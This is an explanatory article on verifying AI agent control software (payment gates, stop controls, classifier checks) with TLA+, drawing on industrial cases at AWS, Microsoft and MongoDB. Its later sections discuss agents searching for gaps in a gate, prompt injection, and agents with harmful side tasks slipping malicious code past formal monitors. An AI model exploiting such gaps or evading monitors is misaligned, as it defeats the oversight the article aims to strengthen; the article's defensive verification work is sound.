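# Verifying the software that monitors and controls AI systems with TLA+

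## What a TLA+ specification is and how it is checked

TLA+ is a mathematical language for describing how a computer system may behave and for checking that no permitted run breaks a stated rule. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed it in the 1990s for systems in which many things happen at once. An engineer writes a specification that states how the system may start, which steps it may take and what must always be true. A program called a model checker then works through the possible runs of a small version of the system. It either finds no violation or returns a run that contains one.

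Companies that let AI models take actions surround those models with ordinary software, and TLA+ suits much of it. An approval gate holds a requested payment or deletion until a person approves it or a rule allows it. A tool broker passes the model's requests to outside services, a sandbox confines the programs that the model runs, and a scheduler decides which of several agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions) goes next. Stop controls halt an agent, and audit logs record what it did. All of these components move from one definite state to the next by rules that somebody wrote. TLA+ is of little use for describing what happens inside the neural network, which does not follow rules of this kind. A specification of a gate therefore includes the model only as a source of requests.

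Testing, the usual way to gain confidence in such software, falls short for concurrent programs. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2026) calls a program correct only if every possible execution has the properties its designers want. He grants that this looks unreasonably strict, and that he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time, which extensive testing can ensure for many programs. But what a concurrent program does can depend on the order in which its independent parts act, and tests reach only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. A program that has run well for years can begin to fail after a small change to the hardware or the operating system. For example, whether a payment gate sends a payment may depend on whether a stop command arrives just before or just after the gate has looked up the approval.

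### Where the language came from

In 1977 Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic as a way to describe what systems do over time. It adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Lamport recalls in *Specifying Systems* (2002) that a single temporal formula could describe a whole system in principle but not in practice, because the logic was ideal for some properties and awkward for others. In the late 1980s he devised a variant, the temporal logic of actions, or TLA, in which formulas can also describe single steps. He described it in a 1991 report, *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, and in a 1994 journal paper of the same title.

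TLA+, which Lamport had designed by about 1995, is the full language built on that logic, and *Specifying Systems* is its textbook and reference manual. Lamport had expected to need programming-language constructs but found that he needed only a robust way to write long formulas. He concluded in his note on the journal paper, *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, that "if you're not writing a program, don't use a programming language." The engineers' specifications he knows of are about 200 to 2,000 lines long, and all but a few lines are ordinary mathematics.

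### A counter in five lines

Suppose a payment gate lets an agent make three payments, then blocks any more until a person has reviewed them. The gate only has to store the number of payments made since the last review.

```
VARIABLE count
Init   == count = 0
Pay    == count < 3 /\ count' = count + 1
Review == count' = 0
Next   == Pay \/ Review
```

The sign `==` names a formula, and `=` means equality. The sign `/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or".

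A *state* assigns a value to every variable, so a state of this gate is a number. A *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states, such as 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 and so on. Lamport compares this to how astronomers describe the earth and the moon, using a function that gives their positions and velocities at each moment. The only difference is that we can pretend a computer system's state changes in separate steps, so we use a sequence instead of a function.

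`Pay` and `Review` are *actions*, which are formulas that are true or false of a pair of successive states. In an action, `count` is the value before the step and `count'` is the value after it. `Pay` is true of the step that takes `count` from 2 to 3. It is false of the step from 2 to 5, because 5 is not 2 + 1, and of the step from 3 to 4, because the condition `count < 3` fails.

The formula `count' = count + 1` relates the values of `count` before and after a step, though programmers tend to read it as an instruction to add one. Suppose the gate has a second variable, `lamp`, for a warning lamp on the reviewer's desk. The formula for `Pay` does not mention `lamp`, so it allows a payment after which the lamp has any value. To keep the lamp the same, the specification's author has to add `UNCHANGED lamp`, short for `lamp' = lamp`. *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+* (Merz, 2025),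 a summer-school course by a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, stresses that actions are predicates and not statements, so they must also cover what stays the same. This is tedious to write, but it lets a reader see exactly what each step leaves unchanged.

`Next` lists the steps that the gate may take. When `count` is 2, both a payment and a review are possible. The formula doesn't specify which will happen or how likely each is, so a model checker explores both. This is called nondeterminism, and it allows a specification to include an agent whose choices nobody can predict.

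### Reading the specification aloud

Two more lines complete the specification.

```
vars == <<count>>
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

`Spec` is true of a behaviour if the behaviour starts in a state that satisfies `Init` and every step after that either satisfies `Next` or leaves all the variables unchanged. The expression `[Next]_vars` abbreviates `Next \/ vars' = vars`, where `vars` is the list of all variables, and the empty box `[]` in front of it means "always". Almost every TLA+ specification has a line of this form. It describes the whole system in one formula, which is true of the behaviours that the design permits and false of the rest. To claim that the system has some property `P` is to claim that `Spec => P` holds for every behaviour, where `=>` means "implies".

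Every specification should allow *stuttering steps*, which leave its own variables unchanged. *The Specification Language TLA* (2016) gives the standard example, a clock that displays only the hour. A clock that displays hours and minutes should satisfy the specification of an hour clock, since it does everything an hour clock does. But its hour changes only on every sixtieth step, so it would violate a specification that required a new hour at each step. Lamport writes on a Microsoft Research page that he saw in 1983 that allowing stuttering steps solves this problem. In another note, *Stuttering Steps*, he compares executions to videos, where adding frames to the video of one system lets it also show the states of a more detailed one.

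The gate's specification must also allow steps that leave `count` unchanged, because between two payments the real software writes log lines, renews network connections and answers other requests. Because `Spec` allows these steps, engineers can compare its seven lines of TLA+ with a far more detailed description of the same gate. Merz states the general theorem that inserting or deleting finite repetitions of a state never changes whether a behaviour satisfies a TLA formula.

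The drawback is that `Spec` also permits the behaviour 0, 0, 0 and so on for ever, in which no agent pays and nobody reviews anything. A system that has finished its work looks the same, because behaviours are infinite by convention and the last state repeats. Whoever writes the specification has to add a condition to rule out idleness where it matters.

### Invariants, safety, liveness and fairness

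An *invariant* is a statement about a single state that holds in every state the system can reach. In a working lift, for example, the doors are closed whenever the car is between floors. For the counter, the invariant `count \in 0..3` means that the count is always a whole number from 0 to 3. TLA+ has no built-in types, so engineers usually begin with an invariant like this one, often named `TypeOK`, to catch nonsense values. What a system does next depends only on its current state, so if a rule refers to a past event ("somebody approved this payment earlier"), a variable must record that event.

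Many invariants for gates take the form `paid => approved`. The arrow means "implies", and it confuses newcomers because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Lamport justifies this convention with the example "if n is greater than 3, then n is greater than 1", which should be true for every n, including 0 and 2. So if a mistake in the specification makes payment impossible, `paid => approved` holds in every state.

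Invariants are one kind of *safety property*, a property whose violation shows in a finite part of a run. Another kind is an *action property*, which is about steps. For example, a taxi meter must never run backwards during a ride. Two consecutive readings are enough to prove a violation, although neither is wrong by itself. The counter would violate a similar property, because a review takes `count` from 3 back to 0.

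If a safety property fails, the checker produces a *counterexample*, a sequence of states that leads to the violation. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial in the TLA+ project's documentation, uses this to solve an old puzzle, how to measure out four gallons with a three-gallon jug and a five-gallon jug. The specification lists the permitted moves (fill a jug, empty it, pour one into the other) and includes the invariant that no jug ever holds four gallons. The invariant is false, and the checker's counterexample is the solution to the puzzle. Similarly, if an engineer wrongly claims that no unapproved payment can leave a gate, the counterexample is the order of events that lets one out.

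A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, for example that every posted letter eventually arrives. However long the addressee has waited, the letter could still come, so no finite part of a run can refute the property. A counterexample must be an infinite run, which a checker presents as a path that ends in a loop. Merz defines safety and liveness exactly, following Alpern and Schneider's 1985 definitions. A property is a safety property if a behaviour satisfies it exactly when each finite beginning of that behaviour has some continuation that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has such a continuation. Every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

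Designers of gates need both safety and liveness properties. A gate that refuses every request satisfies "no payment without approval", and only a liveness property such as "every approved payment eventually goes out" rules it out. For a stop control, "eventually" is too weak, because a stop that takes a year to work would satisfy it. Requiring the stop to work within a fixed time is a safety property. Lamport shows how to specify such a time limit, but the method does not cover average speed.

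*Fairness* rules out idleness by requiring that a step which is possible often enough eventually happens. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible must eventually occur, just as a customer who stays at a bakery counter eventually gets served. Strong fairness also covers a step that is interrupted but keeps becoming possible again, so a caller who keeps redialling a number that is sometimes busy eventually gets through.

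In the counter, `Spec` does not require a review ever to happen. The behaviour 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on satisfies `Spec` but violates `[]<>(count = 0)`, the property that the count returns to 0 again and again. Adding `/\ WF_vars(Review)` to `Spec` fixes this. A review that changes the count is possible whenever the count is above 0, so the count can no longer stay above 0 for ever without a review taking place. The added condition assumes that somebody will do the reviews, which depends on staffing and cannot be verified by the checker.

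Engineers can leave out fairness conditions when they check safety properties, because fairness conditions on the individual actions of `Next` never rule out a finite run that `Spec` permits. Lamport thinks that safety properties, which involve almost no temporal logic, are all that most engineers need to know about. The symbols below include most of what a reader will meet in such specifications.

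| Written | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `A == B` | A is a name for B |
| `P /\ Q`, `P \/ Q`, `~P` | P and Q; P or Q or both; not P |
| `P => Q` | if P then Q (true whenever P is false) |
| `x \in S` | x is an element of the set S |
| `\A x \in S : P`, `\E x \in S : P` | P for every x in S; P for at least one x in S |
| `f[x]` | the entry for x in the table f, such as the status of request x |
| `[f EXCEPT ![x] = v]` | the table f with v as the entry for x |
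| `x'` | the value of x after the step |
| `UNCHANGED x` | x has the same value before and after |
| `[A]_v` | the step satisfies A or leaves v unchanged |
| `[]P`, `<>P` | always P; eventually P |
| `P ~> Q` | whenever P holds, Q holds then or later |
| `WF_v(A)`, `SF_v(A)` | weak fairness of A; strong fairness of A |

### The tools

TLC, written by Yuan Yu, is the older of the two model checkers for TLA+. It explores every state that a finite instance of the specification can reach, starting with those the fewest steps from an initial state, and checks the invariants in each. If an invariant fails, TLC prints a shortest sequence of steps to the state that violates it.

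Apalache, the other model checker, gives a constraint solver one large formula instead of listing states. The formula has a solution exactly when some run of a chosen length ends in a violation. Apalache can sometimes handle specifications with infinitely many states, but a pass covers only runs up to the chosen length, which is ten steps by default. Merz points out that, when used this way, Apalache also ignores temporal properties such as liveness.

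TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, checks proofs that people write in TLA+ itself. These proofs are nested, with each step broken down into smaller ones. A proof can hold for any number of agents or requests, but Lamport concedes that writing one takes more time than engineers generally have.

PlusCal is a second way to write a specification, for people who prefer something that looks like a program. A translator turns its C-like pseudocode into TLA+ of the standard form, which the usual tools can then check. Labels in the pseudocode mark what happens as a single indivisible step, so an author who places them carelessly can leave out the orders of events that cause trouble.

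Merz opens his course with a short Java program that manages a queue of limited size. Producers add items and consumers remove them. A producer goes to sleep if the queue is full, and a consumer goes to sleep if it is empty. Each successful operation wakes one sleeping process, which may be a producer or a consumer. Merz models the program in PlusCal and runs TLC on the smallest instance, with one producer, one consumer and room for one item. TLC finds no errors. With a second consumer, it finds a deadlock, a state in which no process can do anything more.

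The deadlock can arise as follows. Both consumers find the queue empty and go to sleep. The producer adds an item, which wakes the first consumer, then tries to add another, finds the queue full and goes to sleep too. The first consumer takes the item and wakes a sleeping process, in this case the second consumer. Both consumers now find the queue empty and go back to sleep, leaving no process awake to wake the others. Merz fixes this by distinguishing between waking a producer and waking a consumer. He then checks the invariant that some producer is awake when the queue is empty and some consumer is awake when it is full. A tool broker could contain such a queue, with agents as the producers and workers that carry out approved requests as the consumers.

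Few people would find that run by reading the Java, but TLC finds it at once. Although the instance with one consumer passed, that was no evidence about the instance with two. Every result from a model checker holds only for the *bounds* of the instance, which are the numbers of agents, requests and messages that the engineer chose. Lamport calls checking small instances very effective at detecting errors, but leaves engineers to judge whether it gives enough confidence in the whole program.

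### A design and its code

The tools check a design, not the code that implements it. TLC checks the formula `count < 3 /\ count' = count + 1`, in which the comparison and the addition are one indivisible step. A programmer may well write them as two steps in Python or Java. Two requests that arrive together can then both read a count of 2 and pass the comparison, so that the agent makes four payments under a limit of three. The check of the specification is still correct, but the code doesn't follow the specification. In principle, the code itself could be written as a TLA+ formula, and engineers can translate a short program by hand, but Lamport notes that the length of real programs and the complexity of their languages usually make this impractical. Engineers therefore specify the few parts of a system where the order of events matters and correct the design while it is still easy to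 change. They need separate evidence that the code follows the design.

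## What companies have specified in TLA+ and what they found

Writing a specification can take an engineer weeks, so a team building a gate or a stop control first has to decide whether it is worth the time. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on this question. The best evidence comes from companies, mostly makers of databases and cloud services, that have reported what they specified, how long it took and which defects they found.

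### A data-loss bug at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used TLA+ since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) traces its adoption to Chris Newcombe, an engineer who was dissatisfied that several distributed systems he had designed and reviewed still had bugs, even though his colleagues considered them successful. He had assumed that formal methods, mathematical techniques that include TLA+, worked only for tiny problems. He changed his mind when Pamela Zave used the language Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-regarded protocol from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy but found no practical way to describe the nested data structures that AWS needed, so he switched to TLA+.

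The first big success was with DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. DynamoDB keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres and must keep them consistent when machines fail. Tim Rath, who designed this mechanism, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also run it under heavy load on real hardware for long periods and written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions of the design.

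Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. He ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. A small, complicated part of the algorithm passed. When he checked the wider algorithm, which handles failures and recovery, TLC found a sequence of events that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug, and Rath is convinced that more of them would have missed it too.

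A run of 35 unlucky steps can be likely enough to matter. Newcombe and colleagues note that AWS engineers have observed many combinations of events at least as complicated, and that people are bad at judging how rare an event is in a system that handles millions of requests per second.

TLC later found two more serious bugs in other algorithms, and Rath fixed all three. After the launch, he designed a way to move data between data centres. He added it to his existing specification, and TLC showed that his first design would have introduced another bug. The specification had taken weeks to write, but he could extend it quickly.

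An earlier version of the article, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), gives results for six components. The line counts leave out comments.

| Component | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 lines of PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, background redistribution of data | 645 lines of PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
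| DynamoDB, replication and group membership | 939 lines of TLA+ | 3 bugs, some needing 35 steps to appear |
| EBS (virtual disks), volume management | 102 lines of PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, lock-free data structure | 223 lines of PlusCal | More confidence, but a missed liveness bug |
| Lock manager, replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines of TLA+ | 1 bug, and a check of an aggressive optimisation |

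The only failure in the table is the liveness bug, which the engineers missed because they did not check liveness. A payment gate that had passed only safety checks could likewise leave approved payments stuck.

Several of these bugs were in repairs and improvements to a working design. A bug in one S3 algorithm got through several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the algorithm, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix. When Munteanu added it to the specification, TLC showed that the same problem could still arise in a different way. Only a second, stronger fix passed. In Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, Jason Gustafson found four cases in which the replication protocol could have lost data. His first fix also had a subtle bug. Engineers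 who patch a gate after an incident run the same risk of introducing or missing a bug, and are probably under more time pressure.

### What it costs to learn

Newcombe and colleagues report that AWS engineers, from beginners to the most senior, learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. Some did so on evenings and weekends, without any training. By 2015, seven teams had used it on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans.

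*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that when AWS took formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. Brooker and Desai attribute this to the language's resemblance to mathematics. Their account is compatible with the earlier report, because the first users included enthusiasts who taught themselves and others who had a pressing problem. Two to three weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for a motivated engineer but probably too low for a team assigned to use TLA+.

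Many AWS teams now use P, a language in which developers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages, which is how most of them already think about their systems. AWS has developed P since 2019 and used it, for example, to check the redesign that made S3 return the latest version of a file on every read. AWS still uses TLA+ as well. Its engineers modelled the commit protocol of Aurora, a relational database, in both languages and found a way to reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half without giving up any safety property.

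AWS engineers often say that TLA+ helped them make their systems faster. They say they removed locks and relaxed rules about message order in ways they would not have dared to try without a model checker. Designers of an approval gate will be tempted to make similar changes, such as removing a second lookup of the approval, because every check adds delay.

### What the users of a database can see

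A small team at Microsoft used TLA+ to work out what the Cosmos DB database promises its users. Cosmos DB stores copies of data around the world and offers five levels of consistency. At the strongest level, a read returns the latest durable write, while at the weakest it may return an old value for a while. *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) specifies only what a client might observe and leaves out the database's internals. The team worked from the public documentation, and Rowe, an engineer on Cosmos DB, corrected each draft. The work took two person-months and produced 390 lines, including comments and blank lines.

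The specification has only four variables. One is a log of all writes, and another marks how much of the log is durable because a majority of the copies already contain it. A failure that loses data is a single action. In a simplified form, with new names, it looks like this:

```
LoseData == \E n \in durable..(Len(log) - 1) :
               /\ log' = SubSeq(log, 1, n)
               /\ failovers' = failovers + 1
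               /\ UNCHANGED durable
```

The action keeps the first `n` entries of the log and discards the rest. `n` can be any value that leaves the durable part intact, and the action can happen at any time. These four lines cover many of the ways real servers can fail. A specification of a gate can treat crashes the same way, by stating what a crash may erase and omitting how the crash happens.

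Hackett and colleagues used TLC to check 14 safety properties and 10 liveness properties on logs of up to six writes, along with random runs of up to 100 steps. They found two problems in the documentation. In one, the documentation said that a consistency level called consistent prefix guaranteed that a client would never see writes out of order. Suppose there are five copies of the data, and a write succeeds once three of them have it. Value A goes to copies 1, 2 and 3, and the newer value B goes to copies 1, 4 and 5. A client that reads from copy 5 and then from copy 2 sees B followed by A. Consistent prefix therefore guarantees no more than the weakest level does for single reads and writes, and Microsoft rewrote the passage that said otherwise.

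The other problem was a set of 13 bullet points about what clients in different regions should expect. Twelve of them named either consistent prefix or the weakest level, so the distinctions between them looked redundant. Microsoft agreed that the argument was correct for single reads and writes but kept the bullet points, because the two levels differ for transactions, which the specification leaves out. The specification was therefore not enough to justify the proposed change to the documentation.

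An outage in another Microsoft service had prompted the project. One server wrote the details of a task to Cosmos DB and put a message in a queue. A second server, in another region, picked up the message but could not find the details. The fault had been in production for 26 days when a customer found it, and the outage affected thousands of subscriptions over 28 days. Microsoft's internal review blamed a change in delays between regions, but Hackett and colleagues found a deeper cause in how the service used Cosmos DB. Under the consistency level it used, a reader is sure to see a particular write only if it presents a token from the session that made the write, and the two servers never exchanged tokens. The error had always been possible, and the change in delays only made it common. When Hackett and colleagues modelled the two servers in a short PlusCal program, TLC produced the failure.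 It disappeared when the first server passed its token to the second. The person who wrote the internal review agreed that the explanation made sense. Hackett and colleagues built the model after the outage and knew what they were looking for, so the result doesn't show that a specification would have prevented the outage.

An approval gate can easily have the same structure. Suppose one server records that a reviewer has withdrawn an approval, and another reads the record just before it sends the payment. If the database may return an old value, the second server may read the approval but not its withdrawal. Hackett and colleagues also describe how Cosmos DB may complete a write after reporting to the client that it failed. A gate that treats a write reported as failed as never having happened, and tries again, could record the same payment twice.

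### When the specification is wrong

Microsoft's first draft specifications contained mistakes. One version treated a strongly consistent write as an indivisible step, until Rowe explained that other clients could see such a write before it was complete. The correction took two to three days. Hackett and colleagues concede that only manual review could reveal any remaining errors, because Cosmos DB is too large and complex for an automated comparison between the specification and the code to be practical.

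MongoDB, another database company, had a similar experience with transactions, which let a customer group several operations so that all of them take effect or none do. A blog post, *Modular verification of MongoDB Transactions using TLA+* (2025), dates transactions across several documents to 2018, well before the company published a specification of the distributed version. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (2020) reports that TLA+ also helped MongoDB's engineers at the design stage of a new protocol for changing the membership of a group of servers.

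*Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB* (Schultz and Demirbas, 2025) specifies the transaction protocol in 571 lines of TLA+ and the storage engine beneath it in another 332. The main property checked is snapshot isolation, which means that each transaction must read from one consistent snapshot of the data, and two transactions that run at the same time and write to the same item must not both succeed. The largest check covered two shards (groups of servers that each hold part of the data), two data items, three timestamps and two transactions of at most two operations each. Even this small instance has 8,454,961 distinct states, which TLC explored in 3 minutes and 20 seconds without finding a violation.

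An early version of the specification wrongly assumed that a transaction's view of the data is fixed when the transaction starts. Suppose transaction 1 writes an item and prepares to commit. Transaction 2 then starts with a read timestamp of 3, and transaction 1 commits with a timestamp of 2. Since 2 comes before 3, transaction 2 must see the write, even though transaction 1 committed after transaction 2 started. MongoDB's storage engine handled this correctly, and differences between its behaviour and the specification's revealed the mistake. When the specification omits this detail, TLC finds a 27-step violation of snapshot isolation in a few minutes.

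The example supports the use of small instances, since two transactions were enough to produce a violation that few people would think of. But TLC could not have shown whether the database or the specification was at fault. Finding that out required testing the running software with cases generated from the specification. A team that specifies a gate before building it has no running software to compare the specification with, so it depends more on review by people who know the planned components.

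Schultz and Demirbas also measured how restrictive the design is by counting the histories of committed operations that it permits. When they let reads at a weaker isolation level go ahead without waiting for other transactions that were about to commit, the count rose from 378 to 388 and the isolation property still held, so the database could allow slightly more concurrency. A similar count could show whether one gate design blocks more than another that enforces the same rule. Schultz and Demirbas report no defect in MongoDB's product and do not say how long the work took.

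### Chips, and an assumption that failed

Hardware engineers were the first to use TLA+ in industry, because mistakes in silicon are expensive to correct. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* quotes a 2008 report by Robert Beers of Intel on a new processor. The processor's cache-coherence protocol, the rules that keep its copies of the same memory in agreement, was specified in TLA+ before detailed circuit design began. The verification team filed 45 issues, and a design lead said they had found hundreds of bugs.

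Only one bug in the areas the team covered reached the finished chip. The team missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that a piece of logic would never interact with particular protocols. A similar claim about agent-control software would be that every payment goes through the gate. If the agent can also reach the bank through a forgotten login, the gate still passes its check, but payments can go out without approval.

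Lamport also quotes Chuck Thacker on the Xbox 360, a games console whose processor came from IBM. Thacker and an intern were modelling the memory protocol in TLA+ when they found a subtle bug. IBM told them it could not happen, but a couple of weeks later agreed that the bug was real and that its own tests would not have caught it. The bug would have made consoles freeze after about four hours of use, and Microsoft would almost certainly have missed its Christmas launch.

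None of these systems involves AI models. The TLA+ Foundation, which now maintains Lamport's list and accepts additions from the public, has added entries on MongoDB, Oracle and Google, but none on a system that trains or serves AI models or controls agents. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2026) lists the industrial uses of TLA+ as cloud infrastructure, replication protocols, databases, operating-system code and hardware. Companies rarely publish their specifications, so they may well use TLA+ in AI infrastructure without saying so. For now, though, the case for specifying an agent's gate rests on experience with other kinds of software.

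### How much weight the record can bear

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who did the work and were pleased with it, or who wanted their colleagues to take it up. Lamport begins his own version of the list, last changed in January 2019, by warning that industrial use is hard to find out about and that he knew of several cases only because he had contacts at the companies. Engineers who tried TLA+ and gave up have little reason to write about it. The accounts also contain little about the effort of keeping a specification up to date as the software changes.

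AWS's engineers claim that they would not have found their bugs in any other way. They may be right, but no second team spent the same few weeks reviewing and testing the same design. DynamoDB comes closest to such a comparison, since Rath had already examined his design with informal proofs. He believes that the specification was more reliable and took less time. However, he understood the design better by the time he wrote the specification, which may explain some of the time saved.

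Two engineers at AWS independently specified the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same bug. This suggests that the result does not depend much on who writes the specification, although both engineers were capable enthusiasts. At Microsoft, Cheng Huang's team specified a data structure purely to practise PlusCal. The team was confident in the code, which had been through careful review and days of stress testing, but TLC found a safety violation. This example is more persuasive than most because the team did not suspect a bug when they chose it.

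Model checking can find bugs that occur in practice, even if no user has reported them yet. Lamport repeats an example from Hillel Wayne. David Turner modelled part of Elasticsearch, a search engine that had been in production for a long time, and found a bug that no user had reported. The developers fixed it in the next version. Later, a user still running the old version reported a strange concurrency problem, and the bug Turner had found turned out to be the cause.

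These cases are good evidence that TLA+, with a few weeks to a few months of work, can find serious design errors that competent reviewers and testers have missed. A manager can't tell from them how often that will happen, or whether the same time would be better spent on something else.

### What a gate shares with a database, and what it does not

Agent-control software has many of the features that made TLA+ useful in these cases. Several agents send requests at once while reviewers approve, refuse and change their minds. A gate can crash after it sends a payment but before it records the payment. When a reply is lost, the agent or the broker retries, and the gate must recognise the second request as a repeat. AWS's engineers include all such events in their specifications, from network errors and restarts to human operators' actions, and let TLC combine them in any order.

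Retries cause a second kind of trouble, which TLA+ handles badly. A brief slowdown can make clients time out and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the system further, so it may stay overloaded long after the original cause has gone. No step in such a run breaks a rule. Brooker and Desai call these failures one of the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems, and say AWS increasingly uses simulation to study them. Agents that keep resubmitting blocked requests could overload a gate in the same way and delay a stop command that TLC had shown to be correct.

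The biggest difference between the two kinds of system is the agent, which may look for a gap in the gate and try it repeatedly if it benefits from doing so. The failures in AWS's specifications, such as a disk failing, are accidents. An unpredictable agent is not technically new, because a database's specification already allows its clients to send any permitted request in any order. AWS worries about rare sequences because it handles so many requests. A gate may handle only a few hundred a day, but its designers can't rely on rarity either if the agent has some control over the order of events, which strengthens the case for an exhaustive search.

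An agent may also do things that the specification does not include. It can send a malformed request that the gate's code mishandles, or describe a payment misleadingly to the person who approves it. AWS faces a problem like the first with Firecracker, which runs customers' untrusted programs in isolated virtual machines. These programs reach the host through emulated devices, which are a critical security boundary. The Firecracker team used Kani, a tool that reasons about Rust code, to prove key properties that hold whatever an untrusted program does. The proof covers the code itself, where a malformed request would do damage. A team with a similar boundary around an agent could use TLA+ for the order of approvals, payments and stops, and a tool like Kani for the code that reads the agent's requests.

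## Deciding which claims about a monitor TLA+ can settle

A team that builds a payment gate will want to make promises about it to customers and auditors. TLA+ can settle only some of these promises, and the ones it can settle may be worded much like the ones it can't. For example, it can settle the claim that the gate blocks every payment that the classifier flags, where the classifier is a program, often another AI model, that labels requests as harmful or harmless. That claim depends only on rules that the gate's programmers wrote. TLA+ can't settle the claim that the gate blocks every harmful payment, because that also depends on what counts as harm and how well the classifier recognises it.

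A claim suits TLA+ if it is true or false of a single run and concerns variables that change by known rules. The table applies this test to eleven claims. Settling a claim can also mean refuting it. For example, a gate that crashes after sending a payment but before recording it may well pay twice, and TLC would find that run.

| Claim | Can TLA+ settle it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes out before its approval | Yes | An invariant |
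| Each approved payment goes out at most once, even if the gate crashes and restarts | Yes | An invariant, with crashes among the permitted steps |
| Two workers never handle the same request at once | Yes | An invariant |
| No payment that the classifier flags goes out | Yes | An invariant |
| No payment goes out after the gate has received a stop | Yes | An action property |
| Every approved payment eventually goes out | Yes | A liveness property and fairness conditions |
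| The gate stops within two seconds of a command | Partly | A clock in the specification and assumed limits on delays |
| One agent cannot learn about another's requests from the gate's replies | Partly | A specification with two copies of the gate |
| At most 2% of harmful requests get through | No | Measurement, or a probabilistic model checker |
| The classifier recognises harmful messages | No | Tests on labelled examples |
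| The model means no harm | No | Research on the model itself |

### A model that may output anything

The specification allows the agent to make any request at any time and the classifier to return any verdict, without predicting what the language model behind the requests will do.

```
Ask      == \E r \in Requests :
               /\ asked' = asked \cup {r}
               /\ UNCHANGED <<verdict, sent>>
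Classify == \E r \in asked, v \in {"flagged", "clear"} :
               /\ verdict[r] = "none"
               /\ verdict' = [verdict EXCEPT ![r] = v]
               /\ UNCHANGED <<asked, sent>>
Send     == \E r \in asked :
               /\ verdict[r] = "clear"
               /\ sent' = sent \cup {r}
               /\ UNCHANGED <<asked, verdict>>
```

`Requests` is the set of all requests the agent could make, and `asked \cup {r}` is the set `asked` with `r` added. Every verdict starts as "none". The invariant is `\A r \in Requests : verdict[r] = "flagged" => r \notin sent`, which means that no flagged request has been sent. It holds regardless of the classifier's accuracy, because the gate sends only cleared requests and a verdict never changes once given.

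If an engineer deletes the line `verdict[r] = "none"`, the classifier can examine a request again, and the invariant fails. TLC would show the classifier clearing a payment, the gate sending it, and the classifier then flagging it. The team has to decide whether the gate or the wording of the rule is wrong.

The blog post *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* describes this device as a process that may return any possible string at every step. Whatever a real model does, its requests form one of the sequences that the specification permits, so a safety property that holds for all of those sequences holds for that one. The result still holds for a new version of the model, and under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It assumes that every effect passes through the gate.

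*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice for a monitor of agents that type commands into a terminal. The paper assumes that an attacker knows the monitor's whole policy and can make the agent issue any command, but cannot bypass or alter the monitor.

A liveness check cannot show that an agent will finish a task if the model allows the agent to do anything, including nothing. Engineers can still check that the gate eventually does its own part, such as sending a payment after approval.

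The blog post also raises the objection that some counterexamples may need outputs no real model would produce, and that these can be hard to tell from real design flaws. This matters less if the counterexample consists of ordinary requests in an awkward order, since an agent or an attacker could find that order by accident or by searching. If a counterexample needs an absurd output, the engineer can restrict `Ask` to rule it out. The result then depends on that restriction, so the gate's code should enforce it.

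### A verified gate behind a fallible classifier

Suppose agents send a gate 500 harmful requests in a year and its classifier misses 2% of them. On average, the classifier flags 490 and clears 10. The gate has passed its check, so it blocks all 490 and sends all 10, as the specification requires. If the misses are independent, the chance that the classifier catches all 500 is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 24,000.

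The check still has some value. If a timing bug in an unverified gate let through one in every hundred flagged requests, about five more harmful payments would go out. To reduce the other ten, the team needs a better classifier or a further safeguard. Suppose a human reviewer looks at every cleared payment and misses 10% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, the expected number falls from ten to one. TLA+ can establish that no payment skips the reviewer, but not that the mistakes are independent, and a message that fools the classifier may well fool a tired reviewer too.

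Sistla and colleagues give some idea of how much misbehaviour rules of this kind cannot catch. They replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, in which some agents had a harmful side task. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent can write malicious code into a file it has permission to edit without breaking any rule about files.

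### Probabilities

A specification lists the possible steps but not how likely they are. An engineer could mark some requests as harmful, count those that go out and write an invariant that the count never exceeds 10. TLC would refute it with a run in which the classifier misses the first 11 harmful requests, however unlikely that run is.

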